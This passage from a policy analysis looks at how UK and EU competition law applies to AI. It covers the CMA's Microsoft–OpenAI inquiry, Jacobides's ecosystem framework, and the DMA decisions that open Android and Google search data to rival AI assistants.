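Since January 2025, the CMA has also been able to review a deal if one party has a 33 percent share of supply and more than £350 million in UK turnover, provided the other has a link to the UK. This could make a deal like Amazon's easier to review, since Amazon is one of the largest cloud providers in the UK and the lab's own sales would matter less. But the ordinary turnover threshold rose to £100 million at the same time, and by spring 2025 the CMA faced legislative curbs on its "unusually broad" merger powers, according to the law firm Weil.

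### Microsoft and OpenAI under the merger test

The CMA did not investigate Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, because the AI sector was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. By the time OpenAI became important, the deadline for challenging that investment had long passed. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) therefore examines only whether Microsoft had gone from material influence to de facto control.

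The inquiry followed a crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, most of the staff threatened to leave, and the board reinstated Altman within days. The CMA concluded that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support. But Microsoft had learned of the dismissal less than an hour before it became public, and OpenAI's staff and executives had also put pressure on the board. The CMA therefore saw Microsoft as an influence on events rather than their main cause.

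The CMA found stronger evidence of influence in the companies' everyday dealings. Microsoft's hold over computing power had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI also consulted Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The CMA removed much of the detail from the published decision at the companies' request, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft stopped it.

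However, OpenAI had found new investors and made some decisions against Microsoft's interests. In January 2025 the companies also relaxed Microsoft's exclusive right to supply computing power. The CMA gave this change particular weight when it decided, six weeks later, that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but not control. The inquiry may have encouraged the companies to loosen their ties, although the CMA linked the change to OpenAI's demand for computing power.

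Critics noticed that the CMA formally opened the inquiry only a day before closing it. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* quotes the campaign group Foxglove, which blamed Big Tech's influence over the prime minister. The dates are weak evidence for this, because the CMA had already spent 15 months on the case. Its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that it first asked for comments in December 2023.

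The companies have loosened their ties further since then. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced in April 2026:

- OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider, though they normally appear first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.
- Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a percentage of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, while Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share.
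- Microsoft remains a major shareholder.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was 27 percent after a restructuring in October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s AI Bet Keeps Paying Off Across Cloud, Copilot and Code*. A stake of that size can bring influence, but it does not by itself let Microsoft decide what OpenAI does. A review of the current terms would probably end the same way if it followed the CMA's 2025 reasoning.

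Amazon's planned $50 billion investment in OpenAI, reported by the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026), might be easier to review than Microsoft's partnership. The CMA has not found that Amazon already influences OpenAI, so it would need to show only that the deal gave Amazon material influence over OpenAI, provided the deal met the size tests. The law may therefore apply more easily to a new investor that reduces OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft than to Microsoft itself.

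### The same partnership as an ecosystem

Using Jacobides's framework, we would instead ask who holds the bottleneck, who sets terms for complementors, how each side earns money, and what customers can switch to. The answers below apply his framework to Microsoft and OpenAI, but they are not his published assessment of the deal.

When Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power, it controlled the bottleneck that Jacobides had identified in the AI sector in 2021. OpenAI now also has a cloud deal with Google and plans to use two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's chips, so it can play these suppliers off against each other. A smaller lab has less bargaining power and may still have to choose among the same few companies.

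The complementors include businesses that build their own products on OpenAI's models. OpenAI sets the prices and conditions for using its models, but Microsoft used to have a strong position too, because OpenAI had to use Azure to run the service that connects outside software to them. The new terms remove that restriction. They do not specify how long Azure's head start on new products lasts, and its length could matter a great deal to rival clouds. Amazon is now the only outside cloud company with the right to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents.

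Microsoft earns money from OpenAI by renting it computing power, taking part of its revenue, and owning shares in it. Microsoft also sells Copilot, an assistant that competes with ChatGPT. It can therefore profit even when a customer chooses ChatGPT, much as Apple profited from Google's search business while the two competed in phones. That may weaken Microsoft's incentive to compete with OpenAI, though the cap on revenue payments limits the effect.

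Customers have more choice than in 2023. They can get OpenAI's models from other clouds, and Microsoft is moving to a mix of its own and other companies' models, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026). Companies that use Copilot throughout their Microsoft office software may find it harder to switch. A customer who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic's Claude can also still benefit the same investor, because Microsoft owns part of both companies.

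Microsoft and OpenAI have become less dependent on each other, but AI labs and Big Tech companies as a group have become more closely connected. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each have an investment in or a supply deal with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Under merger control, authorities examine each of these links separately and may find that none amounts to control, whereas in an ecosystem analysis they can consider the links together. Under Greece's abandoned Article 2A, an authority counting independent ecosystems would have had to decide whether companies with such ties were independent.

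None of this proves that customers are worse off. The hyperscalers may have formed so many ties because they are competing hard for the labs' business. To show harm, an authority would need evidence that the ties had raised prices, kept out other labs or led the hyperscalers to hold back their own models.

### Do the deals protect Big Tech or fund its rivals?

Civil-society groups asked the CMA to investigate the partnerships and, if necessary, undo them. A joint submission published by the free-expression group Article 19 (2024) compares them with the partnerships through which Google defended its position in search. It argues that authorities could have kept search open by acting early, and that Google's monopoly will now be difficult and expensive to unwind. Microsoft's 2019 deal with OpenAI supports the point about timing. The deal looked too unimportant to investigate when it was made,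 and by the time the CMA considered it, it was too late to challenge Microsoft's original influence.

The International Center for Law and Economics, an American research group that opposes intervention, argues that the deals create competition by funding rivals to the incumbents. Training leading models is so expensive that a lab without a rich partner might never compete. The think tank ITIF made a narrower legal argument in *Comments to the Competition and Markets Authority Regarding the Microsoft-Mistral AI Partnership* (2024), that the deal was not a merger and the CMA should leave it alone. Eight days later, the CMA agreed that the deal was outside its merger jurisdiction.

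OpenAI's history gives the funding argument some support. Microsoft's money helped build a lab that now sells through Microsoft's competitors, and the companies ended most of the exclusivity without an order from any authority. Forcing them apart in 2023 might have left OpenAI short of computing power. But Microsoft's investment could make OpenAI a stronger rival to Google and still strengthen Microsoft. The CMA worried that it could discourage OpenAI from working with Microsoft's competitors.

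Thibault Schrepel, a competition law scholar in Amsterdam, focuses on increasing returns, where a company's lead grows because each gain makes the next one easier. One example is the feedback between users and data that Jacobides and colleagues described in 2021. Schrepel and the MIT computer scientist Alex Pentland applied the idea of increasing returns to foundation models in 2023. It suggests judging a partnership by whether it gives one company an advantage that keeps growing or helps another lab catch up. That may be a better guide to harm than the size of a shareholding, but it is hard to measure, and OpenAI's rise suggests that an early lead in user data is not always decisive.

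Other scholars think the real problem is dependence, which a test for control misses. The economist Cecilia Rikap argues that large technology companies can steer AI start-ups through funding and access to the cloud without owning them. The CMA already takes some account of this, since dependence on one supplier can amount to material influence. But a lab that divides its business among three hyperscalers may escape the influence of any one of them and still be unable to operate without the group, and merger control has no good way to address that kind of dependence.

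Other parts of competition law could still apply. The CMA stressed that its OpenAI decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. The rules against restrictive agreements can apply even when neither company controls the other, so an authority could examine a single term, such as Amazon's exclusive right to distribute Frontier. The authority would have to show that the term harmed competition. A successful case would remove the term but might not change the lab's dependence on a few suppliers of computing power.

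## Should AI services be covered by advance rules on access and interoperability?

In merger and abuse cases, an authority must prove its case against a particular deal or practice. Advance rules largely remove that burden. Jacobides accepts that competition law needs updating in this direction, but he thinks the EU drafted its rules before working out where platforms get their power. In July 2026 the European Commission used those rules to open Google's Android system and search data to rival AI services. The UK is moving in the same direction with a more tailored regime.

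### Gatekeepers to what?

In 2021, when the DMA was still a proposal, Jacobides and Lianos criticised it for identifying gatekeepers by "absolute measures", which in practice means size. Under the final law, the Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it runs a platform with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU, and has either annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion. In their ProMarket article, Jacobides and Lianos accept that such measures catch some key firms, but ask what those firms are gatekeepers to and what makes them powerful.

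Whether AI services should be covered by advance rules depends on more than how many users they have. A messaging app and a phone's operating system might each have 100 million users, but people can install several messaging apps and usually carry one phone. The owner of the operating system can therefore block rivals from reaching those users much more effectively. Jacobides and Lianos want regulators to find such bottlenecks first, then examine how the company makes money to see whether it has a reason to abuse its position as well as the means. They thought the CMA had understood this better than the Commission.

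The final DMA partly addresses the objection, because the Commission designates particular services, such as Android or Google Search, and can designate a company below the thresholds after an investigation. Size tests are also quick to apply and hard to dispute, which is much of their appeal after abuse cases that lasted a decade. But gatekeepers with very different business models still face largely the same duties.

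Jacobides's advisory firm, Evolution Ltd, published the white paper *Regulating Big Tech in Europe* in 2020, in the same month that the Commission proposed the DMA. The paper focused on Google, Apple and Facebook because of their influence on media and information. It predicted that the rules then under discussion would have a limited but not trivial effect on the three companies. It also attributed part of Europe's enthusiasm for regulation to geopolitics, and argued for a level playing field between European, American and Chinese firms. It added that European technology would need initiative from industry as well as competition policy.

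Evolution's summary of the paper offers principles on business models, data and how firms make money, rather than a remedy for each company. The summary does not name a funder, which matters because Evolution works with large technology firms.

Jacobides has written less about interoperability, the ability of different companies' products to work together. His 2021 article on AI describes how "edge" devices, such as a camera that recognises faces, run models trained in the cloud. Jacobides and colleagues wrote that regulators might push for common standards between cloud and edge computing, which could let a customer combine one company's devices with another's cloud. They also wrote that future rules "might set data free" to enable competition. In both cases they were describing what regulators might do, not recommending it.

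### Opening Android to rival assistants

Article 6(7) of the DMA requires Google to give other companies free access to the Android features that its own services use. On 27 January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how this duty applies to AI, and separate proceedings on search data. Such proceedings specify how a company must meet an existing duty and cannot end in a fine. The Commission adopted decisions in both proceedings on 16 July, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

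An AI assistant depends on the operating system at every step. To order dinner, it has to detect its wake word, interpret the screen, operate the delivery app and get enough of the phone's computing power to do all this quickly. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes many of the necessary features as available almost exclusively to Gemini, Google's own assistant. About 60 percent of European mobile users have Android devices.

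The decision covers 11 features. Google must let rival assistants:

- start when the user speaks a wake word or holds down the home button
- read data that other apps have agreed to share, and follow what is on the screen, if the user consents
- carry out tasks in other apps, including Gmail, Calendar and Maps
- use the AI models already on the phone, or run their own on the same terms as Google's

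Rivals must get free access that works as well as Google's own, on phones from every manufacturer. When Google adds a function to one of these features, they must get it at the same time as Google's own services. Google has until 1 August 2027 to make most of the changes, and another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

The Commission's final decision gave Google more control than its April draft did. For five features, including screen automation and access to other apps' data, Google may require assistants to meet privacy and security standards before it gives them access. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) points out that these are almost exactly the features a rival most needs. Google defines the detailed criteria, approves the certifying bodies and can temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence that the assistant is harming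 users. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission refused to let a gatekeeper choose who benefits from Article 6(7).

The Commission may have decided, reasonably, that software able to read a person's email and act on it needs more checks than a pair of headphones. But Google has an obvious conflict of interest when it judges whether competitors are safe. Some conditions are also vague, such as being "adequately hardened" against the risks of AI agents. Because Google has to publish fewer progress reports than under the draft, rivals will find it harder to spot problems and complain.

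Jacobides does not seem to have published a view of the decision, but his framework fits it well. Google is the orchestrator, Android is the bottleneck, and the rival assistants are complementors that also compete with Google. The Commission explains what Google is a gatekeeper to, as Jacobides wanted, but says less about how Google makes money. For example, phone makers can still sell the position of default assistant, and an analysis of business models would cover whether Google could use its search profits to outbid everyone else.

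### Sharing Google's search data

Google has had to share search data with other search engines since March 2024. According to PPC Land, which reviewed the Commission's reasoning, only one company had taken a licence under Google's first offer, and it had acquired just a small sample. The data was four and a half months old on average, and a full set for one quarter cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million. Google's privacy filter removed between 90 and 100 percent of distinct queries.

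The July decision sets new terms, which the European Commission explains in a second part of its *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Google must share what people searched for, which results they saw and clicked, and how those results ranked. Recipients can get the data as soon as seven days after a search and for up to five years. They pay Google's cost of sharing it plus a limited return. To qualify, a search service needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, and must either have operated there for two years or be a newer company with more than €50 million in investment. It must also pass an independent audit.

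AI chatbots that search the web also qualify. Google argued that they were virtual assistants rather than search engines, but the Commission replied that a chatbot's search component finds, indexes and ranks web pages as a traditional search engine does. Developers can use the data to help a chatbot find better sources for its answers, but not to train a general-purpose model. The decision could therefore help OpenAI or Mistral answer questions about current events, but it does not address the cost of computing power that Jacobides and colleagues described in 2021.

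Jacobides and Ma left the details open in their 2024 data-sharing proposal. The Commission has now settled them for Google Search, in more than 1,100 numbered paragraphs of reasoning. Data sharing among insurers or law firms would need its own rules, which suggests that the proposal would be slow and expensive to carry out across many industries.

Google objects mainly on privacy grounds. In April it told Politico that its security team had needed less than two hours to link searches to named people under the draft rules. The Commission shared revised measures and an external testing report with Google in June. Under the final version, Google removes queries that contain rare terms and places each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Google also confirmed that it had paid several respondents to take part in the Commission's consultation,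 so some of the public opposition was less independent than it appeared.

Google has appealed both decisions to the EU General Court, as Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports. An appeal does not automatically suspend a decision, so Google must start sharing the data in January 2027 unless the court intervenes.

### Why a standalone chatbot might escape the DMA

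Both decisions rely on services that the Commission designated in 2023, Android and Google Search. The DMA applies only to listed types of platform, and generative AI is not one of them. To cover a company that offers only a chatbot or a model, the Commission would have to classify its product as an existing type, such as search engine or virtual assistant, and then designate it.

The Commission published its first review of the DMA on 28 April 2026 and concluded that it was too early to amend the law. According to Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*, the Commission will pursue AI services when companies build them into designated platforms, or when they could fit a type of service the law already covers. It was more open to changing the duties for cloud computing. Pinsent Masons reports that the Commission opened three investigations in late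 2025, two into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and one into whether the DMA's current duties suit cloud markets. These investigations may matter more to AI labs than any rule on chatbots, because the labs depend on rented computing power.

The search decision may also have narrowed the gap. If ChatGPT counts as a search engine when OpenAI asks Google for data, the Commission could presumably treat it as one when considering new gatekeepers. Google prefers to label ChatGPT a virtual assistant, but that category is also on the DMA's list. The decision's pricing rules already allow Google to charge an extra margin to a search service large enough to be a gatekeeper.

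A company that only rents its models to other businesses is harder to fit into the DMA's list of services. Thousands of firms might build products on its models and depend on its terms, which would make it an orchestrator in Jacobides's sense, but its service might still not be on the list. His complaint about size thresholds therefore also applies to the list, since both can exclude a company before anyone has examined its power.

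### The UK's tailored rules

The CMA can write conduct requirements for a company only after finding that the company has substantial, entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in a particular digital activity. This is closer to the order Jacobides wants, in which analysis comes before rules. By September 2026 the CMA had made three designations, in search and mobile platforms. Its October 2025 designation of Google covered AI-generated answers in search results but not the separate Gemini assistant.

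| Service | Measure | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Google search | Publishers can keep their content out of AI features in search results | Imposed 3 June 2026 |
| Google search | Fair ranking and data portability | Imposed 17 June 2026 |
| Google search on Android and Chrome | Users choose their search service, with AI assistants among the options | Proposed; decision expected by the end of 2026 |
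| Microsoft business software | Strategic market status | Proposed; decision due by 13 February 2027 |
| Amazon and Microsoft cloud services | Changes announced by the companies | Under review |

Under the choice proposal, which the CMA (2026) revised in September, people would choose a search service when they first used an Android phone or Chrome, and again every year. ChatGPT or Perplexity could appear on the list if they met technical and security requirements. Wraight (2026) reports in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* that the CMA was still analysing responses in early November. A choice screen may not change many habits. The economist Scott Morton (2026) calls Google's search choice screens in the EU "unhelpful" in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*.

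The Microsoft case most closely matches Jacobides's ideas. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) would designate Microsoft for its "business software ecosystem" rather than for a single product. Possible measures include limits on how Microsoft bundles its software and easier connections for other developers, according to Telecompaper's *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft*. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, reports that the CMA is also looking at rivals to Copilot. Bundling relates to how a multi-product ecosystem locks customers in, and developer access relates to the rules of a multi-actor ecosystem. The proposal shows that an authority can investigate an ecosystem under existing UK law, though the shared vocabulary does not show that the CMA took its approach from Jacobides.

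The CMA has so far relied on persuasion in cloud computing. In March 2026 it welcomed steps by Microsoft and Amazon on interoperability and on egress fees, which customers pay to move data out of a cloud. In October it concluded that the companies could do more. On 19 November it asked for evidence on how developers use Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines, and tools that control access. Common standards would depend on details like these. The inquiry covers moving between clouds, not the link between cloud and edge devices that Jacobides and colleagues mentioned in 2021.

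### Should authorities act before AI markets settle?

In a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, written before the final Android decision, Scott Morton argues for acting now. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are competing hard, but she thinks the market could still tip quickly. Most people use one phone, so an assistant that works badly on it loses them. Feedback between users and data could also favour the company with the most users. She compares Google's reservation of Android features for Gemini with the payments that made Google the default search engine on most phones. Authorities in Europe and the US spent more than a decade on that problem, largely without success.

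Jacobides and Lianos made the same point about tipping in 2021, and Jacobides would probably accept Scott Morton's account of the bottleneck, but he is less confident about what rules can achieve. Scott Morton predicted that the April draft, if adopted and enforced, would prevent a monopoly in AI services. That prediction is now less certain, because the final decision gives Google later deadlines and a role in certifying its competitors. She also sees a gap in the decision's coverage and wants a separate investigation of the partnership involving Gemini that Apple and Google announced in January 2026. Jacobides's interest in how rival ecosystems share profits suggests he would agree.

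Maurice Stucke and Ariel Ezrachi, two competition law scholars, also favour early action. In *Antitrust & AI Supply Chains* they warn that a few established technology ecosystems could extend their power into the supply chain for foundation models. They are probably the closest to Jacobides of the scholars compared here, because they too examine how power extends across connected products. Jacobides places more emphasis on understanding each ecosystem's business model before writing the rules.

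The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra expect the market for the most capable foundation models to tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several. This is because a model is very expensive to train and much cheaper to supply to one more customer. They want authorities to keep the market open to challengers and to stop a leading model maker from extending its position into the products built on its models. They also see a role for regulators in setting quality standards for leading models, including safety and interoperability, because competition may be too weak to do so. Jacobides and colleagues described similar cost barriers in 2021. His proposals for overseeing AI in layers could include such standards, though he has not made the natural-monopoly argument for them.

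Max von Thun and Daniel Hanley go further in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, a 2024 report from the Open Markets Institute and Mozilla. They call on governments to combine merger control, antitrust cases and platform rules to keep AI open. Jacobides shares their concern about Big Tech's control of computing power and data, but he puts more emphasis on what orchestrators contribute, and his writing on AI doesn't propose a comparable programme of enforcement.

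The International Center for Law and Economics opposes extending the current approach to cover AI. Its scholars Dirk Auer and Geoffrey Manne cite ChatGPT's success against companies with far more user data. That example weakens Scott Morton's feedback argument, as it did Jacobides's. Advance rules can also delay products. In 2024, Apple held back some AI features in the EU, citing the DMA. Jacobides also worries about regulating AI before understanding it, but he rejects the conclusion that existing competition law is enough.

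ChatGPT's success is better evidence against early rules for models than against opening Android. OpenAI could reach people through a website without Google's permission, but an assistant that operates other apps needs access that only the owner of the operating system can give. Android's position is long established, so the Commission did not have to predict which AI company would win before acting. Jacobides's test starts with the bottleneck, so it would support access rules for phones sooner than for a chatbot or model whose users can easily switch.
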